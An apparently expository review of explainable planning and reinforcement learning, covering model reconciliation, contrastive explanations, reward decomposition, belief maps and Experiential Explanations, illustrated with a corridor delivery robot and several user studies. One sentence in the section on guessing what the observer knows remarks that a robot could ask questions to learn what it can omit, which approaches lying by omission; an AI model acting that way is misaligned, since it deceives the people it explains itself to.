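Suppose the observer in the corridor doesn't know that the stairs are dangerous, that a cupboard in the hall is locked, and that a door on the detour opens automatically. The observer thinks the robot has to push the door open, but passing through it takes one move either way. The original method assumes that every action has a definite outcome, so the example adds the expected cost of a fall to the cost of passing the stairs. The direct route then costs 14 and the middle route 11, while the observer believes they cost 4 and 8.

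Chakraborti and colleagues define four types of explanation, which select different facts from these three:

- A **model patch explanation** contains every difference between the two models, so the robot mentions the stairs, the cupboard and the door.
- A **plan patch explanation** contains only differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. The detour goes through the door but not past the stairs, so the robot mentions only the door.
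- A **minimally complete explanation** is the smallest set of updates that makes the plan optimal in the observer's model. Here this is the danger of the stairs.
- A **minimally monotonic explanation** is the smallest complete set that stays complete whatever other differences the observer later learns about. Here this is also the danger alone, because the cupboard and the door don't change any costs.

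| Explanation | What the robot mentions | Costs the observer then sees (direct, middle, detour) | Confidence in the true goal after three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Stairs, cupboard, door | 14, 11, 10 | 93% |
| Plan patch | Door | 4, 8, 10 | 4% |
| Minimally complete | Stairs | 14, 11, 10 | 93% |
| Minimally monotonic | Stairs | 14, 11, 10 | 93% |

The plan patch fails because the reason for the detour has to do with the routes the robot did not take. An observer who knows everything about the detour can still think the stairs are better.

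The last column comes from the earlier inverse planning calculation, with β = 1. Learning about the stairs restores the observer's confidence to about 93%, while hearing only about the door leaves it at 4%.

These figures assume, as the method does, that the observer fully accepts the update. The caretaker who has passed the stairs safely for years is more sceptical, and the robot's statement alone raises their belief in the danger only from 5% to 32%. But the detour is also evidence, and if the caretaker considers both the statement and the three moves, their confidence that the robot is going to the room is about 82%. A partly believed explanation can therefore have most of the effect of a fully believed one, as long as the behaviour would make little sense without it.

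The example treats the danger as one fact, but a planner that stores a separate cost for each action would need two updates. If the robot corrected only the direct route's cost to 14, the observer would still prefer the middle route, with its cost of 8. The number of updates in a "minimal" explanation therefore depends partly on how the programmer divided the world into facts.

### Searching for the smallest correction

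To compare two models, Chakraborti and colleagues write each as a list of elementary statements. Typical entries state that the starting state includes some fact, that an action requires it, or that an action has a certain cost. The program can then move from one model towards the other by adding or removing one statement at a time. It finds a minimally complete explanation as follows:

1. Put the observer's model, with no edits, into a queue.
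2. Take out the model with the fewest edits and compute the cheapest plan in it.
3. If the robot's plan costs no more than that, stop. The edits made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise, make each possible single edit that brings this model closer to the robot's, add the resulting models to the queue, and go back to step 2.

The program tries smaller sets of edits before larger ones, so the first set that works is as small as possible. In the corridor, it first finds that the direct route is best in the unedited model. It then tries the three facts one at a time and stops at the danger of the stairs. A programmer can also give some edits a higher penalty, for example because they are harder to explain, without changing the rest of the procedure.

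With ten differences there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one it tests. To save time, it first tries edits to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the observer. In the corridor example, it would try the stairs and the door before the cupboard. This ordering doesn't rule out any solution, because an edit that affects neither plan can't make the robot's plan look better compared with the other.

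Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on three standard planning problems, using artificial observers whose models lacked randomly chosen preconditions and effects. In the block-stacking and planetary-rover problems, the observer's model differed from the robot's in ten ways. The minimally complete explanations contained two or three updates for block stacking and one or two for the rover. In the package-delivery problems, the models differed in five ways, and the explanations contained four or five updates. Explanations can be short only when most of the differences are irrelevant to the plan.

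The search also slowed sharply as the number of differences between the models grew. For four block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models had three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they had ten.

A faster version replaces the test of optimality with three simpler checks. The plan has to work in the edited model, and each of its actions has to contribute to it. In addition, either the plan must have a lower cost than it had in the observer's original model, or the plan the observer expected must no longer be possible. The faster version usually found explanations of the same size, but in two of the delivery problems it stopped at three updates when a complete explanation needed five.

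The third check would also fail in the corridor, where it would reject the one fact that explains the detour, that the stairs are dangerous. This fact doesn't lower the detour's cost, which is 10 in both models. Nor does it make the direct route impossible, because the robot gets up after a fall and continues. The check suits the differences in the experiments better, because a missing precondition often made the expected plan impossible there, whereas in the corridor the expected plan works but costs too much.

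### Explanations that later facts can undo

In the corridor example, the minimally complete and minimally monotonic explanations are the same. Chakraborti and colleagues use the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, to show how they can differ. Before it moves, the robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this sees the robot tuck its arm before carrying a block and thinks the step wastes time.

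The minimally complete explanation is that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked. Once the user knows this, the plan is optimal in their model. But if the user later learns that the torso also has to be low, and doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, they will think the robot has left out a step, and the plan will look wrong again.

The minimally monotonic explanation consists of two other facts, that moving requires a low torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The plan is still optimal if the user then learns that moving also requires a tucked arm. The shorter explanation is not part of the longer one, so a robot that starts with the shorter one can't always reach the longer one by adding facts.

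To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the program starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts that the robot can leave out. The plan must stay optimal whichever of these facts the observer learns. The robot then explains the remaining facts. If leaving out a set of facts makes the plan look suboptimal, the program skips every larger set that includes it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the robot's and observer's models, this reduced the number of models the program had to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

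Even after hearing the two facts, the user might think that the robot could have lowered its torso without tucking its arm, which would take the same number of steps. Completeness guarantees only that no other plan looks better than the robot's, so a user may still ask why the robot chose it over an equally good one.

Several explanations can also tie for the fewest updates to the observer's model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, cites a study in which people valued some of these explanations more than others, although they were equivalent in theory. The number of updates is therefore only a rough measure of how good an explanation will seem.

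### Two studies with people

The method is based on a theory of what people need to know, but the 2017 paper tested only the computation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reported two studies of a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot works inside a damaged building while a human commander outside uses a map from before the disaster. Rubble has blocked some paths and collapsed walls have opened others, so the robot's best route may look foolish or impossible on the commander's map.

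In the first study, participants took the robot's role. They saw both maps and a plan, and marked corrections on the commander's map to convince the commander that the plan was correct and optimal. Each participant explained 12 plans. Twelve people received only these instructions, and another ten were also told to use as little information as possible. These numbers exclude five people who misread the instructions.

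When participants were not asked to be brief, they mostly gave the full model patch. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest this was because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit. When participants were asked to be brief, most explanations were minimally complete.

Sreedharan and colleagues take the second result as a sign that people naturally produce explanations of this type. The evidence for that is weak, because the instructions nearly stated the definition by asking participants to show that the plan was optimal with the least information that would do so. The result shows that people can find minimally complete explanations on a small map, but when nobody asked them to be brief, they preferred to tell their teammate everything.

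Most participants agreed that map updates were necessary to explain the plans, but they were less sure that the updates were sufficient. Participants who had to be brief were less confident on both points. The written comments suggest why participants were less sure about sufficiency. Many added explanations in their own words, and some of these compared the plan with a particular alternative or worked out the costs of both. A corrected map contains everything needed for such a comparison, but the commander still has to make it. In the corridor, someone who has just learned the chance and cost of a fall must still work out that the direct route comes to 14 and the middle route to 11.

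Some participants left out facts that the commander could infer from watching the robot. If the robot drives through a corridor that is blocked on the commander's map, the commander can conclude that the corridor is clear. This works for facts about the route the robot takes. The delivery robot's observer can see that the automatic door opens, but can't learn about the stairs this way because the robot avoids them.

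In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw a plan and decided whether it was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could skip a map without losing points. Those who asked for an explanation of the robot's optimal plan randomly received a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation.

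The great majority of participants who asked for an explanation judged the plan correctly. But for the two complete types of explanation, the correct answer was always that the plan was optimal, so a participant who just trusted the robot would also have been right. Plan patches are a better test because, on a few maps, the patch showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best one. Participants mostly recognised this, so they were evidently using the content of the explanation and not just trusting the robot.

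The plan patches in this study were also stronger than the original kind because, according to Sreedharan and colleagues, they took into account one plan that was optimal in the participant's own model. In the corridor, such a patch would include the danger of the stairs, because the direct route passes them. The study therefore doesn't show how people cope with a patch that covers only the robot's own route.

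In the questionnaire afterwards, most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The sample was small. The two models differed only in the map, and rubble is easy to draw and understand, so the results provide little evidence about explaining a difference in costs or abilities.

### Guessing what the observer knows

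The explanations in both studies drew on an exact copy of the commander's map, which a robot in a real building would not have. The robot can instead list the points on which it is unsure what the observer believes, and treat every combination of those beliefs as a possible observer. With four such points, there are 16 possible observers. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a *conformant explanation*, a single set of updates that makes the plan optimal for every possible observer.

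The program only has to test the two most extreme of the 16 models. In the most permissive model, every path the observer might think is open counts as open, and actions require as little as possible. In the strictest model, every doubtful path is closed, and actions require as much as possible. If the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive model, no alternative can beat it in any of the others, since they offer fewer options. If the plan also works in the strictest model, it works in all of them. The same method lets a robot explain a plan to several people at once when their beliefs differ.

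The drawback is that the robot may tell people things they already know. In a search-and-rescue example with 16 possible models, the conformant explanation has three parts, and the commander already knew one of them. The robot can avoid this by asking first. If the commander says they already know that a certain path has collapsed, the plan may make sense without an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot can also use such questions to learn what it can get away with omitting, which comes close to lying by omission.

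This approach handles uncertainty about which facts the observer believes and what they think actions require or achieve, but it assumes that all possible observers share the same costs. It would not cover a delivery robot that doesn't know whether the observer thinks a fall is as bad as 50 moves or 100.

A robot can also explain itself without an explicit model of the observer. Researchers can give people different facts, record their reactions to the robot's actions, and train a program to predict which actions will make sense to someone who knows a given set of facts. The robot then looks for the set that takes the least effort to communicate and after which every step of its plan should make sense. This requires data from people whose beliefs are similar to those of the eventual user. The program also learns what people find satisfactory, and no longer checks that the plan is optimal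 in a corrected model.

### Observers who don't finish the calculation

The method assumes that an observer with the right facts will see that the plan is best. In the second search-and-rescue study, participants asked for explanations about a third of the time even when the plan was already optimal on their own map, so correcting the map could not help. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route.

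The 2020 survey treats users' limited reasoning as a reason they need explanations, separate from the difference between the models. One remedy is to simplify the model by leaving out details that don't matter to the user's question. But Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet model human reasoning accurately enough to predict how much effort a given explanation will require from the user.

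Spreading an explanation over time can reduce that work. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed that a robot should give each part of an explanation just before the action that needs it. They designed three versions:

- In the first, the observer's expected plan has to match everything the robot has done so far as well as its next action.
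- In the second, only the next action has to match, on the assumption that a busy observer won't reconsider earlier ones.
- The third resembles the first but allows for several equally good plans, and it is enough if one of them begins the way the robot's does.

Under any of these versions, the delivery robot would have to mention the stairs before its first move, because the observer would already think that move goes the wrong way. The versions differ more on a longer mission with many unfamiliar steps.

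Zakershahrak and colleagues recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover. The instructions deliberately left out certain facts, such as that the rover has limited storage and must calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants marked each of 30 actions as questionable or not while solving spatial puzzles that kept them busy. Two of the actions were random ones the researchers had added, and participants should have questioned only those.

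| How the robot gave its explanation | Accuracy | Actions questioned (correct number: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally complete, all at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
| Minimally complete, split up at random times | 75% | 8.8 |
| Before the action, matching all actions so far | 86% | 5.3 |
| Before the action, matching the next action only | 85% | 5.3 |
| Before the action, matching any equally good plan | 87% | 4.9 |

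Participants also reported a lower workload with the timed explanations. The parts of an explanation had to arrive when they were relevant, since splitting it at random gave the worst results of all. The amount of information doesn't account for the pattern. The first timed version gave six facts in total, one more than the minimally complete explanation, and the third gave only three, yet the two versions performed about equally well.

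Zakershahrak and colleagues analysed only 94 of the 150 responses, excluding participants who failed to identify the two random actions. Because this removed the people who accepted bad actions, it is hard to tell whether timed explanations also led people to accept them. The results are better evidence that well-timed explanations stop people from suspecting good actions, though even with the best version, participants questioned roughly three good actions on average.

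### Different words for the same cup

A robot can only correct a person's model in words the person understands. This is easier with planning programs because an engineer writes their facts and actions by hand, usually with readable names. But Sreedharan and colleagues note that many systems that learn from data develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human terms.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that deals with part of this problem. The system is for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments with everyday tasks. The user asks in ordinary language why the robot can't do something. A language model then compares the question with the robot's records to find where the two disagree, so the robot doesn't need a full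 model of the user.

Suppose the user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup. The system works through these checks:

1. It looks for a matching type of object in the robot's database, where the cup may have the name "green mug". If it finds none, the robot explains that it doesn't know such objects.
2. It checks whether the robot could in fact carry out the action now. If so, there is no real disagreement, and the robot says that it can do it.
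3. It checks whether the robot has located such an object in the room. If not, the robot explains that it can't see one.
4. It checks whether an unmet condition is blocking the action, and if so, the robot names it. For example, it can't pour from a bottle that it isn't holding. If no such condition exists, the robot explains that it has not learned that action.

The user can also correct the robot. If it refuses to open a drawer because it has recorded the drawer as already open, the user can object that the drawer is closed, and the system updates the record. If the robot has overlooked an object, the same language model, which can also interpret images, examines the camera picture and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. Users can correct facts about the current scene this way, but teaching the robot a new type of object or action often requires an expert.

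The original version of model reconciliation changes only the observer's model, which makes sense if the robot is right. Besch and colleagues allow that the person may be right, as when a user sees a cup that the robot's camera missed. But a user can also be wrong. If the caretaker could overwrite the delivery robot's record of the stairs, the robot would start taking the direct route, with a one in ten chance of falling.

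The system answers questions about why the robot can't do something. The delivery robot can take the stairs, but avoids them because the detour has a lower expected cost. None of the four checks compares costs, so the system would only tell the observer that the robot can take the stairs. The system also relies on names that mean something in English, such as "green mug". The language model can match "greenish cup" to "green mug", but it would have nothing to match if the robot's records contained only unlabelled numbers, such as a Q-value for each action.

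## How can an agent answer "why not the way I expected?"

A robot can explain itself by model reconciliation without knowing which alternative the observer expected. But observers sometimes name one, for example by asking the delivery robot why it didn't go past the stairs. The robot can then give a contrastive explanation, which compares its own route with the expected one, called the foil. It no longer needs a model of everything the person believes, but it does need to know what would have happened on the other route. A planning program can compute this, but an agent that learned by trial and error often keeps only a single total for each action, with no record of what went into it.

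### Making a planner try the expected route

A planner can answer the question by adding the foil, which is what the person expected, to the problem as a requirement. It then finds the best plan it can that meets the requirement and compares it with the original plan. If the delivery robot has to go past the stairs, its best plan has an expected cost of 14 instead of 10.

In 2021, Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, built a version of this for motion planners, which are programs that work out how a robot should move its body from one position to another without hitting anything. Their program takes these steps:

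1. The user marks a few positions, and the program joins them into a complete trajectory.
2. The program checks whether the robot could carry out this trajectory. If not, it looks for a similar one that the robot could carry out. It does this by minimising the usual cost plus a penalty for the squared distance from the user's trajectory at each time step.
3. It compares the cost of the robot's trajectory with the cost of the foil, corrected if necessary.
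4. If the robot's trajectory costs less, the program reports this. Otherwise, it reports that it would have needed a different starting guess to find the foil.

The last step is there because this kind of planner gradually improves a rough guess and can stop at a mediocre trajectory even when a better one exists.

In one test, a simulated Toyota robot had to grasp a handle, and the researchers, playing a user, asked why it didn't approach from the front. The trajectory they drew collided with an object behind the robot. The program found a similar trajectory without the collision, asked whether the user meant that one, and answered that the robot's own trajectory had a lower cost. "Cost" here meant the sum of the squared changes in position between time steps, which few users would guess. Brandão and colleagues accept that such an answer may need to describe what makes up the difference in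 cost.

Sometimes the user's idea is better than the plan. In another test, the planner had ten seconds to find a way to a shelf, and the user asked why the robot didn't go round the left of the table. The program searched again for longer, found roughly the expected route after about 30 seconds, and told the user that the planner had missed it because of the short time limit. A method that only looked for reasons in favour of the robot's plan would not have found this explanation.

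Brandão and colleagues showed the explanations to 29 roboticists with at least a year's experience in motion planning. Their median satisfaction with the explanations was 6 out of 7, while they were neutral about how well their usual planners explain failures. The survey didn't test whether the explanations helped them understand anything. The explanation about the time limit was true, but three of the roboticists still wanted to know why the route round the table took longer to find, for example because of a narrow gap.

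### Asking in ordinary words

Most people would find it hard to draw a trajectory for a robot arm. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) let users type their questions instead. A language model turns each question into a formal query, conventional planning software computes the answer, and the language model puts that answer into words. Fouilhé and colleagues don't use the language model to plan because they consider such models unreliable at complex planning.

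The foil in this system is a goal that the plan leaves out, not a route. In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but there is no time for both dinner and the match. If the plan includes the match and the parent asks why it doesn't include cooking, the system looks for *conflicts*. A conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. The system picks out the conflicts made up of cooking and goals the plan already achieves, and reports those other goals, in this case the match. If the parent asks how to make time for cooking, the answer is to cancel the match.

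In the corridor, going past the stairs and arriving within eight moves each conflict with avoiding any risk of a fall. But a list of conflicts doesn't show how much one goal is worth relative to another. Fouilhé and colleagues left this out on purpose because their system is meant to help people choose according to their own priorities.

They tested it with 131 people, who had up to 15 minutes to plan an afternoon with 19 possible goals and 224 conflicts. Each goal was worth points. The language-model interface was used by 66 participants, while the other 65 picked questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates.

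| | Language model | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, though users of the language model rated the explanations as more helpful. They asked half as many questions as the fixed-question group, but one question could trigger several queries, and each person's questions triggered about 42 on average. Language model users who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), which may only mean that they tried harder. The fixed-question group showed no such pattern.

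Lay users in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the language-model interface suggested some, and its users picked 62% of their questions from these suggestions. Their most common type of question by far was whether the plan could include further goals. People who ask this want a better plan and may not be puzzled by the one they have. The study therefore shows that a language model can give people easy access to a planner's reasons, but is weaker evidence that it can resolve a surprise. The language model correctly interpreted 91 of a sample of 100 questions, but Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries of the planner's answers were accurate.

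### One number for the whole future

Both of these systems can plan a new route whenever a user asks about one. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent instead learns from experience which actions lead to high rewards, and much of that experience is no longer available when someone asks a question. A standard method, Q-learning, adjusts the Q-value of action *a* in state *s* after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

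Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the max term is the value of the best action there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the value, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With enough practice, the Q-value approaches the total reward the agent can expect.

Suppose the delivery robot had learned its policy this way, with the choice of route simplified to a single action, each cost counted as a negative reward, and γ set to 1. The detour then has a Q-value of −10 and the direct route −14. If someone asks why the robot didn't take the direct route, it can reply that −14 is less than −10. This is correct, but the person learns only that the robot prefers the detour, which they already knew from watching it.

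A reader can't tell from the numbers that falls are involved, because a five-move route with a 5% chance of a fall would also have a Q-value of −10.

One remedy is to split the reward by type before training. According to Yau, Russell and Hadfield, in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name *reward decomposition*. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward and chooses the action with the highest sum. In the corridor, this gives:

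| Route | Steps | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | −10 | −14 |
| Middle | −8 | −3 | −11 |
| Detour | −10 | 0 | −10 |

The robot can now set the detour's extra steps against the falls it avoids, for whichever route the person expected.

The columns add up to the total only if they all describe the same behaviour. Suppose the program trained the "falls" column as if the agent's only goal were to avoid falls. If the robot could still turn back after setting off for the stairs, such an agent would turn back, and the column would show no expected loss. But the "steps" column would describe an agent that walks straight on.

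The engineer also has to choose the types in advance. If steps and falls both count as "travel", the robot can again only compare −10 with −14. The breakdown may also not be enough on its own. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 non-experts an agent playing a simple strategy game. Participants saw bars for each type of expected reward, maps of what the agent was attending to, both, or neither. Only the combination of bars and maps improved people's understanding of how the agent worked.

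### Simulating the foil

A person who asks about the stairs may care more about what would happen there than about how the score breaks down. If the agent has a simulator, or has learned a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, it can predict the outcome of each route and report how the outcomes differ.

It is hard to make the agent follow the foil for long enough. Suppose the program forces the robot to take one step towards the stairs and then lets the learned policy take over. If the middle route doesn't begin with the same step, the robot will step back and take the detour, for a total cost of 12. The program would then report that the person's suggestion adds two moves, without mentioning the stairs.

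van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn the whole question into a policy. They add a bonus to the learned Q-values for the actions the person asked about:

Q_foil(s, a) = Q_learned(s, a) + Q_bonus(s, a)

The bonus has to be large enough to overcome the agent's own preference. In the corridor it would have to exceed 4, the gap between −14 and −10. It shrinks with distance from the place where the person asked the question, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance and σ sets how far the bonus extends. At a distance of 3σ the bonus is almost zero, and the agent returns to its learned policy. The bonus is used only to produce the foil's actions and isn't counted among the consequences.

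The program then simulates both policies. It uses classifiers to translate each simulated state into terms a person would understand, such as being next to a trap, and looks for consequences that occur under only one policy.

Two choices in this procedure could leave out the delivery robot's reason for taking the detour. One version of the method lists only what is unique to the agent's own policy. For the detour, this might be the back corridor and the automatic door, but not the fall, which could only happen on the foil. The program therefore has to list what is unique to the foil as well. Van der Waa and colleagues also suggest that the program can simulate just the most likely course of events. Since the robot has a 90% chance of getting past the stairs safely on the direct route, the comparison would show a safe four-move route against a safe ten-move route, which makes the detour look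 even more foolish. To include the reason for the detour, the program has to follow the unlikely outcomes too and report their probabilities.

In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues asked 82 people to choose between pairs of example explanations for an agent that had to avoid traps and a monster. People preferred explanations of the agent's overall policy to explanations of a single action, and preferred more information to less. The researchers suggest that the single actions may have been too obvious to need explaining. The survey measured which explanations people thought helped them most, not what they understood.

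### What the agent expected to happen

Simulation shows what would happen if the agent acted now, which may not be what the agent learned to expect. Suppose somebody repairs the stairs after the robot is trained. A simulation of the direct route would show no falls, and so no reason for the detour. But the robot would still take the detour, because it learned its Q-values when the stairs were dangerous.

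In 2020, Yau and colleagues argued that no general method can recover an agent's expectations from its Q-values after training, and gave a small example as proof. An agent starts in the middle and moves either up or down. From both the upper and lower positions, one action earns 2 points and the other earns 1. No other move earns anything. A fully trained agent therefore values the starting position and both opening moves at 2, whether it expects to end up at the top or at the bottom, so nobody can tell from these values which it expects.

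The result depends on two assumptions:

- The problem has more than one optimal policy. Yau and colleagues state the theorem for every problem of this kind, but a single example can only show that no method works for all of them.
- The person who interprets the agent has only the values. Someone who also had a map of the example, and knew how the agent chooses between equally good moves, could simply follow it forward. They would learn where it would go now, though not necessarily what it experienced in training.

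The corridor has one optimal policy, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its Q-values are still ambiguous in a similar way, since the five-move route has the same value of −10.

Yau and colleagues conclude that the agent has to collect the missing information while it learns. Alongside the Q-values, their method learns a *belief map*, H(s, a), which records how often the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. The program updates the map whenever it updates the Q-values, and in the same way:

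H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

The term 1(s, a) adds one visit for the current state and action, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning rule with visits in place of rewards.

If both tables start at zero, they stay consistent throughout training, so multiplying each expected number of visits by the reward per visit and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. For the direct route, the map would contain four steps at −1 each and 0.1 falls at −100 each, which gives −14. The robot can subtract one map from the other to find that the direct route has 0.1 expected falls and the detour has none.

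This works only if each state and action has a fixed reward, so a fall has to be a state of its own. Yau and colleagues similarly added separate states to blackjack for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. Belief maps also take a lot of memory. A robot with 100 positions and four actions needs 400 Q-values, but its belief maps have 160,000 entries.

Larger problems require neural networks, which start from random values instead of zero, so the guarantee of consistency no longer holds. Yau and colleagues found that the maps were still informative in practice. In one test, they trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its risk of going bust if it took another card, which explained why it stopped too early. A developer can use such a map to find what the agent got wrong. If the delivery robot had learned an exaggerated risk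 of falling, its map would show that figure, and someone who knew the stairs well could spot the error.

### Experiential Explanations

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) also collect extra information during training, but they aim to help people without technical knowledge. In their opening example, which is similar to the corridor example, a robot takes the lower route around a wall because the upper route, which looks shorter, passes some stairs.

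For each source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs, they train an extra model called an *influence predictor*. It learns from the agent's experience but has no say in what the agent does. Its learning target resembles the one in Q-learning:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

Here, c is the source, and the predictor treats rewards from all other sources as zero. The bars around r_c mean that it ignores the sign, so a penalty of −1 counts as 1. The result measures how strongly the source affects each position, whether the source is good or bad.

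Suppose that stepping onto the stairs gives a penalty of −1 and ends the trip, and that γ is 0.5, the value the researchers used in their first experiment. A position next to the stairs then has an influence of 1, a position two actions away 0.5, and a position three actions away 0.25. When a user asks about a different action, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the agent's own route to the end.
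2. It forces the agent to take the user's action, or a whole sequence of actions if the user specifies one, and then lets the agent continue as usual.
3. It averages each influence over each route and looks for differences.
4. It puts the differences into a prepared sentence, using a phrase the engineer has attached to each reward, such as "fall down stairs".

If the direct route takes the robot within 2, 1, 2 and 3 actions of the stairs, its average influence is 0.56. A detour that stays 3 to 6 actions away might average 0.08. The robot would then tell the user that it is afraid of falling down the stairs on the direct route and that the detour feels safer.

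These figures mostly measure closeness to the stairs rather than expected penalties, because the max term in the formula assumes an agent that heads for the stairs as fast as it can. In the corridor, closeness is a reasonable stand-in for danger, since the robot may fall whenever it passes. In the researchers' test environment, though, an agent is penalised only for stepping onto a dangerous object, so one that never makes a wrong move could pass right beside such an object without penalty, and the predictor would still rate its route as dangerous.

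The prepared sentences for this environment give reasons for the agent's choice but omit its drawbacks. A user would hear that the detour feels safer, but not that it takes six more moves, whereas reward decomposition would show both.

### The MiniGrid study

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested these explanations with 81 people in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. Participants watched a red triangle travel to a green square in three episodes, and each time predicted whether it would go up or down. Some of the coloured shapes on the way carried a penalty, but participants didn't know which. In the first episode, the program waited for each person's prediction and then put penalties on the shapes on the side they had chosen, so everyone was wrong. Those shapes kept their penalties in the other two episodes.

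After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did. One group also received an Experiential Explanation. Another saw the average Q-value of each route, a third saw a heatmap of the agent's values across the grid, and the rest received no explanation.

| Explanation | Second episode correct | Third episode correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Q-values | 81% | 81% | 67% |
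| Heatmap | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Only the difference between Experiential Explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The groups were small. The percentages correspond to 18 of 21 people with Experiential Explanations and 14 of 21 with Q-values. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so even people without an explanation learned something by watching.

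This is one of the few studies in which every participant starts from a failed expectation, as the observer in the corridor does. But the comparison between explanations is slightly uneven, because participants lacked only one fact, which was which shapes were dangerous. The Experiential Explanation named them, for example as "dangerous blue obstacles", while participants who saw Q-values or heatmaps had to work it out. A plain note that the blue shapes are dangerous might have worked equally well. The study is therefore stronger evidence for telling people the missing fact than for computing it with influence predictors.

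The reasons participants gave for their predictions fit this reading. Among those given Experiential Explanations, 71% referred to the kinds of information they had received, compared with 28% for Q-values and 21% for heatmaps. The other groups relied more on what the agent had done before. Participants also found Experiential Explanations easier to understand, rating them 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for Q-values and 3.0 for heatmaps. Experiential Explanations received the highest average rating on every quality except trust. One participant still wanted to know what made the purple circles feel safer than the blue squares.

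### Do the influence predictors match the agent?

Influence predictors are separate from the agent, so they could give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its behaviour. To test whether the explanations were faithful, Alabdulkarim and colleagues added up the positive influences for each action, subtracted the negative ones, and checked whether the agent chose the highest-scoring action. It did in 72% of cases. A classifier trained on the same influences predicted the agent's choice in 76%.

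Agreement rose to 83% where at least one influence was above 0.1, which covered at least a fifth of the grid, and to over 90% at higher thresholds. With γ at 0.5, a threshold of 0.1 means roughly within four actions of the goal or a danger. The researchers argue that the predictors are therefore most accurate where decisions matter most. Where the goal's influence was above 0.2, the goal predictor alone always matched the agent. But an agent that close to the goal simply walks to it, so perfect agreement there is weak evidence that the agent avoided the blue shapes for the reason it gave. The observer also tends to ask the question much earlier, where the routes divide.

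The second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Alabdulkarim, Mansi and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that has to collect wood, stone and iron and make tools in order to find a diamond. It loses points for making weapons or killing zombies. Fifteen influence predictors track the different achievements. With so many, an average over the whole trip would be hard to interpret, so the program compares only the strongest influences during the action and the five steps after it. It might explain that the agent collected wood in a sparse forest because in the dense forest it would have had to protect its health and avoid zombies.

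In this environment, the predictors' combined values differed from the agent's own values by an average of 3.13% over nine runs on the same map. The 72% agreement measures something else, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The diamond was worth 50 points, and every other achievement between −1 and +1. If the agent's expected total is around 50, the predictors could miss a one-point penalty completely and be off by only 2%. The nine runs also followed the agent's own routes, whereas a contrastive explanation needs accurate values for the foil too.

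Participants in the Crafter study predicted the agent's actions and put its sub-goals in order. The game's pictures were changed, with zombies drawn as ducks and diamonds as torches, presumably so that Minecraft players would have no advantage. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that in both studies, people given Experiential Explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than people given other standard explanations.

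### When would the agent have gone the other way?

All of these methods keep the situation fixed and change the action. Another approach is to look for a situation in which the agent would have chosen the action the person expected. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe two methods of this kind, by Olson and colleagues (2021) and Huber and colleagues (2023). Both generate a *counterfactual state*, a slightly altered version of the current situation in which the agent acts differently.

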